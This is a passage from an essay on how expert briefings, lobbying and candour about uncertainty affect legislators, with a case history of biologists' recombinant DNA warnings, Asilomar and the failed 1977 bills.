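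Grossmann also interviewed the political scientist Christian Fong, who studied members of Congress who joined a committee partway through a session. After a member joined, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills began voting with them more often on the committee's subjects. Persuading a legislator whom others consult may therefore influence more votes than persuading one who works alone.

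Colleagues can also persuade each other across party lines. In another pair of trials, Zelizer randomly chose which bills a bipartisan group of first-term legislators would discuss. *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023) reanalyzed the data and confirmed his results. Among legislators who came to the meetings, discussing a bill raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points, and by about six when the sponsor belonged to the other party. But the discussed bills were no more likely to pass.

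Trust can't be the whole explanation, because the advocate and the lobbyists in Camp's trials also had good relationships in the legislature. Unlike Zelizer, they openly wanted something. The organization that told Brazilian mayors about reminder letters, like Zelizer, had no obvious stake in whether the mayors followed its advice.

How settled an issue is also matters. In the year of Zelizer's first trial, none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee. Members had few other places to learn about veterans' bills, so a one-page briefing could make a difference. Zelizer told Grossmann that he would expect less copying between colleagues on prominent, contested issues, where legislators have much better information. California legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers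 and Facilitators* said that political calculation often outweighs research, especially on controversial subjects such as vaccine mandates.

A new technology often starts out as obscure as those veterans' bills and may end up as contested as vaccine mandates. If so, a specialist's briefing is probably most effective in the early years, before companies and parties have chosen sides. Lobbying early in the life of a single bill may also help. Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists arrived when the text was largely final, and might have had more influence during drafting.

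Briefings and lobbying work best on legislators who are already inclined to agree. Zelizer's briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely cosponsored the bill sponsor's other bills. Among those who did so at an average rate, the cosponsorship rate was 10.7% with a briefing and 5.1% without one.

The skeptics may still have learned something. A legislator adds her name to a bill only once her support is strong enough. If a briefing makes both a strong opponent and a legislator who was almost ready to sign like the bill a little more, only the second will sign, and the records won't show that the opponent's view changed.

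In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already share their goals. A legislator may care about ten issues but have staff for only three. A lobbyist who brings research, political intelligence and draft language makes it easier for her to work on a fourth. This help can get a hearing for a bill that would otherwise have been neglected, even if nobody changes their mind.

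This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with people who agree with them, and why trials that count new supporters may miss much of what lobbying achieves. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration partly fits the theory. Its researchers helped offices with existing work, and the research content of the offices' bills increased. A legislative subsidy should also lead allies to do more on an issue, but the offices in the program were no more likely to introduce a child and family bill.

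### The status quo usually wins

These trials followed particular contacts for a few weeks or months. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied whole policy fights, following 98 issues on which groups had lobbied the US federal government and interviewing hundreds of lobbyists and officials. On most of the issues, policy was the same four years later, but when it did change, it often changed substantially. Having more money than the other side did little to predict who won.

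The researchers' explanation is that existing policy already reflects the balance of power from earlier fights. Anyone who wants to change it has to get a proposal past committees, party leaders and crowded agendas, while its defenders need to stop the proposal only once. The study can't isolate the effect of any one briefing because the lobbying wasn't randomly assigned, but it helps explain how a briefing can gain cosponsors without producing a law. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, observe that many studies examine lobbying's effect on individual legislators, but few connect it to a bill's final outcome.

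A new technology usually has no specific rule governing it, so inertia favors the people building it. If a rule passes, inertia helps keep it in place. This may be one reason to campaign at length for a law even when a quick promise from a minister is available.

### An expert with one meeting

An expert who asks for a meeting may not get one. More than half of the offices that CREDO asked to meet "constituents" granted no meeting, and nearly all the others sent a staffer. Meeting a staffer is still useful. Legislative assistants, who work on the bills, were also the largest group among the congressional staff who answered the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's surveys.

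If she can choose the office, she should probably look for a member who is sympathetic but has done little about the issue so far, ideally one whose lead colleagues follow on the subject. She is unlikely to convert a committed opponent in half an hour, and a committed supporter needs no convincing, though they may well need help with a draft.

It would be sensible for an advocate to ask beforehand what a legislator's office is working on, and to visit while the text of a bill can still change. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, notes that policymakers may have only weeks or months to champion a measure, whereas research takes years. The advocate could bring a constituent who shares her concern, and a page or two that the staffer can pass on. A true story seems to attract about as much attention as a fact sheet, so she can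 start with a story and still leave the data with the staffer.

She should also mention the flaws in her proposal. That may reduce support for it, as the drafting error did in Zelizer's trial, but the office can fix a flaw it knows about. None of these trials tested whether admitting uncertainty makes an expert more or less persuasive.

Even a good meeting usually has no visible result. A campaign that holds many briefings, as the advocacy group ControlAI has done with lawmakers on AI, can be worthwhile even if only one briefing in 20 succeeds. An expert who has only one meeting should offer to answer questions afterward, because the staffer she meets may not need her help until a bill comes up months later.

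## Do experts lose credibility by admitting doubt, taking sides or exaggerating?

How much a warning influences a policymaker depends on what he thinks of the person giving it. If he believes an expert warns about everything, he will learn little from her next warning, even if it is correct. Economists have worked out how much a sensible listener should discount the claims of a speaker with a stake in the listener's decision, and other researchers have tested how people react when scientists take sides or admit doubt. In most of these experiments, scientists lost little credibility by taking sides or admitting doubt, provided they stayed out of party politics and expressed their doubts in numbers. But most participants were members of the public, not policymakers.

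### What a warning is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous. A candid expert would warn him in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 10% of cases where it isn't. An advocate, who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a disaster, would warn him in 95% of the real cases and 80% of the others. To see what each warning is worth, imagine 1,000 such technologies, of which 100 are dangerous:

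| | Candid expert | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous technologies | 80 | 95 |
| Warnings about the 900 safe ones | 90 | 720 |
| Share of all warnings that are correct | 47% | 12% |

The candid expert is eight times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, while the advocate is only about 1.2 times as likely. So a warning from the candid expert should raise the official's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 47%, and a warning from the advocate should raise it only to about 12%.

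The advocate may be sincere. She misses only five of the dangerous technologies, while the candid expert misses 20, and someone who thinks a missed disaster is far worse than a needless ban may think that justifies her false warnings. But the official can't tell her 95 correct warnings from her 720 false ones.

Now suppose the policymaker mistakes the advocate for a candid expert. Her warning raises his estimate to 47%, which may be enough for him to support a ban. If he later learns that she says the same about most harmless technologies, his estimate should fall back to about 12%, and her next warning, about something else, should sway him as little as this one now does. She still gets what she wanted if the ban has already passed and is hard to repeal. But if it needs another vote, or money for inspectors, she may lose his support.

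He may also start to doubt other experts, so a candid one can lose credibility because someone else exaggerated. If he now thinks that any expert who visits him is as likely to be an advocate as to be candid, a candid expert's warning will raise his estimate only to about 18%, because most of the warnings he hears come from advocates. In the 1980s, scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", and their critics feared this kind of damage to science in general.

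Real officials don't do these sums, and many may not discount the advocate's claims enough. She could easily have persuaded the European politicians who found dramatic claims just as persuasive when the evidence was poor as when it was good. The arithmetic shows what she risks if officials find out, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to send it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the best-known model, in which a well-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their aims differ somewhat, the speaker can convey only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls in.

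For example, suppose dangers range from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a scientist always wants the minister to react as if the danger were 20 points higher than it is. If he took her numbers literally, she would add 20. He would expect that and subtract 20, so she would add 40, and soon he would learn nothing from her numbers. In the simplest version of the model, he can believe only two messages, "minor" for dangers below 10 and "serious" for everything else.

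The minister can believe "minor" because the scientist has no reason to misuse it. If the danger is 5, she wants him to react as if it were 25. If she says "minor", he will assume 5, which is 20 too low for her, but if she says "serious", he will assume 55, which is 30 too high. The scientist loses too, because when she discovers a danger of 90, she can't get him to react as if it were more than 55.

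If she wanted him to add 25 points or more, he could learn nothing from her. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that full honesty is possible when the speaker and listener want the same thing, and that talk is worthless when their interests are directly opposed.

Talk becomes more informative when people lose something by lying. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds to the model a second kind of message, which senders are penalized for falsifying. A scientist can send a similar message by publishing a prediction that others can check, or by resigning in protest, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did from the AI company Anthropic in 2026. A resignation is good evidence that the scientist is sincere, but weaker evidence that she is right. In the example, it might move the official's estimate from the 12% that follows an advocate's warning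 toward the 47% that follows a candid expert's, but probably not much further.

A warning that goes against the speaker's interests can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a manufacturer's scientist would warn the official in only 20% of cases where the danger is real, and in 1% where it isn't. She would fail to warn him about most real dangers, but a warning from her should raise his estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 69%.

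Some experimental evidence supports the idea that personal sacrifice matters. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found that people thought a climate scientist much less credible if the scientist's own carbon footprint was high, and that people were also less willing to support the policies the scientist recommended (reviewed in van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*).

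### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists worry that recommending a policy will make them look like the advocate in the example. John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether it does in 2014 with 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Participants read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. In some versions he only described new evidence or discussed the pros and cons of several policies. In others he called for action on climate change in general, lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, or more nuclear power plants.

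Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power. One of the researchers concludes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that scientists should be more careful with specific policies that are unpopular. The nuclear power result doesn't fit the theory very well. Climate scientists aren't known for promoting nuclear power, so listeners judging only his bias might have found him more independent. Participants probably judged him partly by whether they liked the policy.

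A single Facebook post is also a weak test. Participants never saw the interview, and none of the posts was openly partisan. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomes the findings but warns colleagues not to treat them as permission to say anything they like.

Van Sebille's team ran a similar experiment in January 2025 with 996 Dutch adults, who read a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he stayed neutral, and in the other he told everyone to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the advocating professor slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more caring. However, readers who worried little about climate change trusted him a bit less when he advocated, and the advocacy didn't make people feel more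 of a duty to change their own gardens. The advocacy version also admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate and mentioned that the professor had removed his own tiles, so the study can't show which of these things helped him.

Experts may lose more credibility by hiding an aim than by having one. Van Sebille and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Anna Rabinovich and others in which trust fell when scientists tried to persuade people who had expected only information, but not when the scientists were open about their motives. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of an official who discovers that he has been listening to an advocate.

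Experts lose more credibility when they show support for a political party. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of academics with political posts based on real tweets, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000. Respondents rated a strong Republican 39% less credible than a politically neutral scientist, and a strong Democrat 11% less credible. The penalties were 9% for a moderate Republican and 7% for a moderate Democrat.

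Much of the penalty came from people who supported the other party. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic scientists about the same, and Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. An expert who needs votes from both parties should therefore not reveal which party she supports, though she can still say which policy she wants. The results for Dr. Wilson are consistent with this, because he had only recommended policies.

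### Admitting doubt

The best evidence on admitting uncertainty comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower." Other participants read about tigers in India or global warming, and the results were much the same.

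The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by about one point on a seven-point scale. The range lowered it by 0.2 points, which could be chance. Across the four experiments, the range did slightly reduce trust in the number but had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced both kinds of trust, though its effect on trust in the people was small.

The team then tried this on the live *BBC News* website. In an October 2019 article, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)." Of the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterward, those who had seen the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023)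 found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

A range does much less damage than a sentence, perhaps because readers can see from it how wrong the number could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to imagine it. A range may also suggest that somebody has measured the uncertainty. Whatever the reason, an expert who has doubts should say how large they are.

People's prior beliefs may also affect how they react when experts admit doubt. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. Van der Bles's team looked for a related pattern with immigration statistics, but found that people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

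These were mostly statistics about the present, and nobody had to act on them. Vaccines are a harder test because the speaker wants people to act. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read a message that openly described a vaccine's drawbacks, and others read vague reassurance. The open description made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to accept it, and it reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

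Talking openly about vaccine side effects involves a trade-off for a health agency, because some people who put off a vaccination may die. Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who hesitate for a stated reason can still listen to an answer, and that trust will be needed in the next crisis. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't track participants into a later crisis.

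Experts don't always lose credibility by giving a balanced account. The Communication Initiative reports that in a British trial from April 2021, 2,928 adults read either a persuasive vaccine message adapted from the National Health Service website or one of two alternatives. Rewriting the message to give risks, benefits and uncertainties did not reduce trust, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. It made the message slightly more trustworthy to people who had been neutral or negative about the vaccine, the group that would matter most to an expert trying to win over skeptics.

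### Officials and probabilities

None of the experiments in the previous two parts involved politicians. Legislators may react differently because they meet the same experts repeatedly, have staff who can check claims, and hear from lobbyists every day. The nearest substitute is research on national security officials, who often have to base decisions on someone else's estimate of a risk.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) surveyed 407 officials at two American military colleges. Most were US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and a quarter were civilians from agencies such as the State Department. The officials read about imaginary operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the chance was 65%.

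In a group of 199 officials who considered only the hostage raid, average support for it was 5.3 out of 7 when probabilities were given in words and 4.5 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting for more information was higher with numbers, at 4.1 compared with 3.1. Many intelligence analysts avoid numbers because they fear the opposite effect, that a precise figure will make guesswork look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. But the other 35% is harder to forget when the estimate is "65%" than when it is "likely", because an officer can imagine that "likely" means a 90% chance.

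The result was less consistent than these figures suggest. Numbers had almost no effect on average support among another 208 officials, who considered three different operations. They reduced support by about half a point among 1,458 members of the public who read the same scenarios. Friedman and colleagues conclude that officials and the public generally reacted similarly, which gives some reason to think the results on ranges and trust would also hold for officials.

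Putting a number on the uncertainty in a warning may make an official hesitate to approve a risky product, which is what the expert wants. But if the expert is asking for a ban, the number may make the official hesitate to impose it. The experiment compared two ways of expressing the same uncertainty, so it can't show what happens when an expert hides it.

Using numbers also made the officials more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially those who were worst at it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. An expert should probably practise estimating probabilities before telling a minister "90%", because the minister may remember the number if the expert turns out to be wrong.

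### The case against candor

People who prefer stronger messages have good arguments. A minister who receives dozens of warnings a month tends to notice the urgent ones. If a disaster would cost $50 billion, preventing a 10% chance of it is worth up to $5 billion, but a minister in a hurry may hear "There's a 10% chance of a disaster" as "It will probably be fine." An expert who says "This will be a disaster" doesn't have to get the minister to do the multiplication.

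Politicians can also take an expert's doubt as permission to wait, which is usually the easy choice because it offends no industry and leaves nobody in particular to blame. The officials who wanted more information about the hostages were perhaps being sensible. But if Kingdon is right that chances for major change are brief, a minister who asks for another study may never return to the subject, and an expert who kept her credibility by admitting doubt may have no chance to use it.

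Opponents of a technology can exploit doubt about its safety. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism from saying clearly that there was no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out. Robert Böhm and colleagues showed one version or the other to some of the 2,989 US adults in their study, LISAvienna reports. Their paper, *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), reports that the new wording made people less willing to get vaccinated. The effect was similar whatever people's politics, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

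The new wording suggested far more doubt than the evidence supports, so it was not candid. It also reduced trust in the CDC. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) emphasizes that it is arguing for keeping doubt in proportion, not against openness. Still, the result should worry candid experts, because a trade association can quote a scientist's caveat and leave out her conclusion.

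Experts are most tempted to exaggerate when their rivals don't hedge. Suppose a scientist believes there is a 30% chance that a product is dangerous, and the manufacturer's expert tells the minister that the chance is zero. If the scientist says 30% and the minister averages the two estimates, he ends up at 15%. If she says 60%, he ends up at 30%, which she thinks is correct, but she has deceived him about her own estimate.

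This works only while the minister believes both of them. If he discovers that she doubled her number, he may halve the next one, even if she hasn't inflated it. The manufacturer can also hire someone to find out what she did. If she never advises anyone again, he may distrust the scientists who come after her instead.

A better way to handle a rival is to explain to the minister why the manufacturer's estimate of zero is wrong. The charter school experiment suggests that he would also remember the expert's estimate longer if he knew how she had reached it. She can be candid and still tell him clearly what he should do, as the warning about the home batteries did at the end. Böhm recommends that anyone who communicates uncertainty put it in the context of the whole body of research and add a clear recommendation.

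## Did biologists' own warning about recombinant DNA lead to lasting rules?

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the DNA whenever it divides.

The biologists who developed recombinant DNA techniques in the early 1970s were the first to warn about them. They paused some of their own experiments, and within a year the US government had safety rules based on their advice. In 1977, when Congress tried to turn such rules into law, many of the same biologists said the danger was slight after all, and no law passed. The government's existing rules lasted for decades, though by 2015 they restricted very little.

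### Scientists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, phoned Berg to object to putting tumor virus genes into bacteria that grow in people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted other scientists, some of whom were uneasy too, and shelved the experiment.

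The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the pieces stick to each other, whatever organisms they come from. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during the later fight over legislation, so he isn't a neutral historian.

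The participants who stayed for the last morning discussed the risks for about half an hour and voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll (1973), wrote that the technique might create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and that some of the new molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They didn't say how likely this was. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if it saw a need for them.

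The Academy put Berg in charge. He met with six colleagues in April 1974, and later remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better understood. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international conference.

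Fogelman lists the eleven signers in a law article. They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had just shown how to splice genes into bacteria and had a lot to gain from continuing. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute that works on AI risk, reports that every scientist observed the moratorium, even those who disagreed with it.

The warning was unusually credible because officials could see that the signers were giving up experiments they badly wanted to do, and because the signers admitted that nobody knew whether the hazards were real. But the warning was also partly strategic. Grace reports that the signers kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. Many biologists also hoped that if they regulated themselves, nobody else would.

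### Four days at Asilomar

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Berg chose about 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries to attend, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists came on the condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told the participants at the start that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

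The participants spent much of the first three days on technical talks, but they argued over the safety rules that the working groups proposed. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought his working group's proposals for animal viruses were too lax, so he wrote his own minority report, which called for experiments with these viruses to wait until biologists had developed safer ways of carrying the DNA. A day later the group revised its proposals, moving some way toward his position.

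The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, who had written to Berg asking to speak, described what might happen in court if an experiment hurt someone. He said that even the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' research.

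Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. Grace concludes that the session, and Dworkin's talk in particular, scared them into producing recommendations. Dworkin had made them think about what would happen to them if they went home without an agreement, but had told them nothing new about bacteria.

The organizers stayed up that night writing a statement that proposed lifting the moratorium, matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and keeping a few experiments off limits. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes the next morning, but the British biologist Sydney Brenner forced one on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who supported the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, the geneticist Joshua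 Lederberg, and Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording.

The scientists may have been less united than the vote suggests. Grace cites a claim from Cohen and Boyer that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some people were afraid to vote as they believed. The organizers also edited the statement after the vote, which left some participants unhappy.

### Rules from a funder and from a city

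A new NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. This was fast, but the biologists had hardly needed to persuade anyone outside their profession. NIH paid for most of the research, so it could attach conditions to its grants without asking Congress, and the scientists who would have to follow those conditions had largely written them.

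NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. For the most worrying experiments, they required precautions as strict as those once used in developing biological weapons. But *Regulation of Biotechnology Products* explains that the guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money for this research and that NIH could punish violations only by withholding funds, so private companies could legally ignore them.

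Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wasn't satisfied. He called a public hearing for June 1976 and warned that a tiny organism could be as destructive as "a full scale monster." According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, schoolchildren opened the hearing with "This Land Is Your Land," and one participant remembered a city official dressed as the American flag.

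That summer the city council banned all recombinant DNA research for three months and set up a citizens' board to review the subject. The council later extended the ban by four months. The board, most of whose members were not scientists, studied the question for months and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines. The council agreed in February 1977, with some extra local requirements. Many Harvard professors bitterly resented the delay. Still, it is encouraging that the board reached a moderate answer to a technical question while the city's mayor was talking about monsters.

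### The bills of 1977

By then many people in Washington wanted to extend the guidelines to private industry. Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the legislation, wrote in early 1978 that the White House, NIH, the relevant subcommittees and a clear majority of scientists had always agreed on this (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*). Singer, one of those scientists, urged in March 1977 that the guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research, including industry's, but warned against letting every town write its own rules (Singer, 1977).

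Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which went furthest, would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. The House bill, *H.R. 7897* (1977), which Representative Paul Rogers introduced that June, was milder. It gave the job to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included NIH. One of the bills provided for fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *Legislating the Laboratories*, an article by Sullivan, the science editor of *The New York Times*. For a considerable time, a commission like the ones that regulated atomic energy seemed likely, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

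### The people who raised the alarm change their minds

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was the most striking convert. After the 1974 letter, he had stopped some of his own experiments and sent other biologists hundreds of copies of a 16-page memo arguing for tighter restrictions. At Asilomar he proposed weakening K-12, the strain of E. coli that most laboratories used, until it couldn't survive outside the lab. He later told NIH that he had succeeded.

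In April 1977 Curtiss wrote to Fredrickson with evidence for loosening the guidelines and circulated many copies of the letter, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bills. In June he wrote again, this time about problems with how the bills defined recombinant DNA (Curtiss 1977).

That month, 137 of the participants at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, where the alarm had begun four years earlier, signed a protest against the proposed legislation. At another Gordon Conference, 140 of the 164 biologists present signed a similar statement, which said that "no indication of actual danger has been uncovered."

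About 50 researchers also met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, at a workshop that two NIH units sponsored. Some described tests on human volunteers that supported the belief that these bacteria couldn't establish themselves outside the laboratory. On July 14 Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University wrote to Fredrickson that the participants had unanimously agreed that inserting DNA into K-12 in a laboratory couldn't turn it into an epidemic pathogen.

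On October 17, a signer of the 1974 letter wrote that three years of experience had changed his assessment of the risks. He cited the near-unanimous view of K-12 among infectious disease experts, said the hazards were only speculative, and called the House bill unwarranted and unnecessary.

Others lobbied officials directly. Zinder, who had talked about guts in 1974, and other biologists lobbied furiously against a restrictive state bill in New York, leading the governor to veto it in the summer of 1977. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier advised the US government on biological weapons, testified against another state bill the following spring.

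Universities lobbied too, but Harvard wanted a federal law, as long as it stopped places like Cambridge from setting stricter rules. *Playing to Win*, Chira's article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that the university hired a registered lobbyist and drafted its own bill. One congressional aide called the version that reached the House in 1978 "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form." In Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, congressional staff describe Harvard's lobbying as arrogant and aggressive, while Harvard administrators say it wasn't unusually aggressive. Harvard and two other universities also formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities.

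Some of the lobbying was about money. Fornell (1977), a patent administrator, wrote in August that a science-oriented department would properly treat the "proprietary aspects" of his institution's programs. He offered to lobby when the debate intensified again in the fall.

### How the bills failed

Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977. That fall it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned an insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the clones and started again with another carrier. Nobody was harmed, but NIH found out only when a journalist called.

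At a Senate hearing in November, Adlai Stevenson III told two of the university's scientists that they would be responsible if all their colleagues faced new laws. Fredrickson concluded privately that he could no longer rely on scientists' good behavior alone. He thought NIH would have to give up on self-regulation unless a mild federal law was in place within six months.

Early in 1978 Zimmerman described a two-year bill that would apply the guidelines to everyone, with a $5,000 civil penalty, and Fredrickson personally endorsed it. A House committee passed the bill in March. It included a clause limiting local rules, which Harvard's consultant found acceptable (*House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*). But Kennedy wanted to let local governments set stricter rules, and by the summer he was reportedly losing interest. He and Stevenson asked the administration to apply the guidelines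 to everyone under an existing public health law instead. The administration's lawyers advised that this might exceed its authority.

Congress passed no federal statute on recombinant DNA. It's unclear how much the biologists' reassurance contributed to this. Zimmerman blamed the failure of the 1977 bills largely on the many amendments about minor procedures, and perhaps on inertia. Xconomy attributes the final defeat partly to animosity between the chairs of a House committee and its subcommittee.

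Most of the scientists' letters came before the bills died, so the claim that they persuaded Congress not to pass a law passes what Collier calls a hoop test, which keeps the claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. Nobody has produced a smoking gun, such as a note in which Kennedy said the Falmouth report had changed his mind. A dispute over local rules and the usual difficulty of passing legislation might have been enough to stop the bills.

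### Honest revision or a campaign?

In Fredrickson's account, experts at Falmouth finally worked through a calculation that participants at Asilomar had been too rushed to absorb. Berg, too, has emphasized the scientists' openness, which he thinks won them public trust. On this view, biologists warned the public before they knew much and revised their advice as they learned more.

The historian Susan Wright disagrees. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argues that the controversy ended because governments, corporations, scientists and other interests exerted power, not because of the technical problems. Her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) has a chapter called "Derailing Legislation." She thinks the evidence that reached the public and Congress was selective and served to defeat the bills.

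The documents are good evidence that the change of mind was real. Curtiss had been among the most cautious biologists in the country and had stopped some of his own work, so he is unlikely to have wanted looser rules all along. Singer still wanted binding safety rules for industry in 1977, which would be odd for someone who only wanted the government out of the laboratory.

But some scientists opposed a law before they had much of the new evidence. Lederberg had said at Asilomar that he worried about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation." In January 1977, months before Falmouth, Hogness (1977), who had signed the 1974 letter, argued that the NIH guidelines were a better approach than a statute. A person can honestly hold this position while thinking the danger is serious, but the Falmouth findings can't have been the original reason for it.

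Wright's strongest argument is about what the biologists left out. The Falmouth participants had agreed that K-12 couldn't become an epidemic pathogen. The bills also covered the risk that it might still make a technician ill, and experiments that put foreign DNA into other organisms.

In a draft of a joint statement opposing the bills, signers of the 1974 letter conceded that they needed more experiments on a wider variety of organisms. They also drafted several endings, including one that proposed making the guidelines binding under existing law. The October letter judged the whole House bill from the evidence about K-12, without a similar concession. Gorbach's summary was available in July 1977, but the full Falmouth proceedings didn't appear in a journal until 1978, so legislators had the main conclusion well before the details.

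The biologists seem to have framed the evidence strategically. What they told Congress about K-12 was probably true, but it was also the part of the evidence that best suited their case. Opponents of the bills were less justified in comparing them to the Soviet Union's suppression of genetics under Trofim Lysenko, whose mistaken theories the government enforced. Sullivan found the comparison questionable because Congress was trying to decide what was safe, not what was true. Zimmerman pointed out that the safety standards would have been the same NIH guidelines that most of the scientists already supported.

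The most likely explanation is that most of these biologists did change their minds, and then argued the way people usually do when they want to stop a bill. Legislators had reason to trust the biologists' reassurance in 1977 less than their warning in 1974, even though the biologists knew more by then. The warning had gone against their own interests, while the reassurance suited those interests and was therefore weaker evidence of safety.

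Berg himself gives Wright some support. He told Grace that Congress lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products. Wright's comparison with Britain also suggests that interests mattered. The British advisory committee included trade union representatives for laboratory workers, and between 1976 and 1978 British policy differed from American policy although scientists in both countries could read the same research. Both countries later loosened their controls. The evidence may have eventually persuaded them, or they may have feared losing a new industry.

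### What survived

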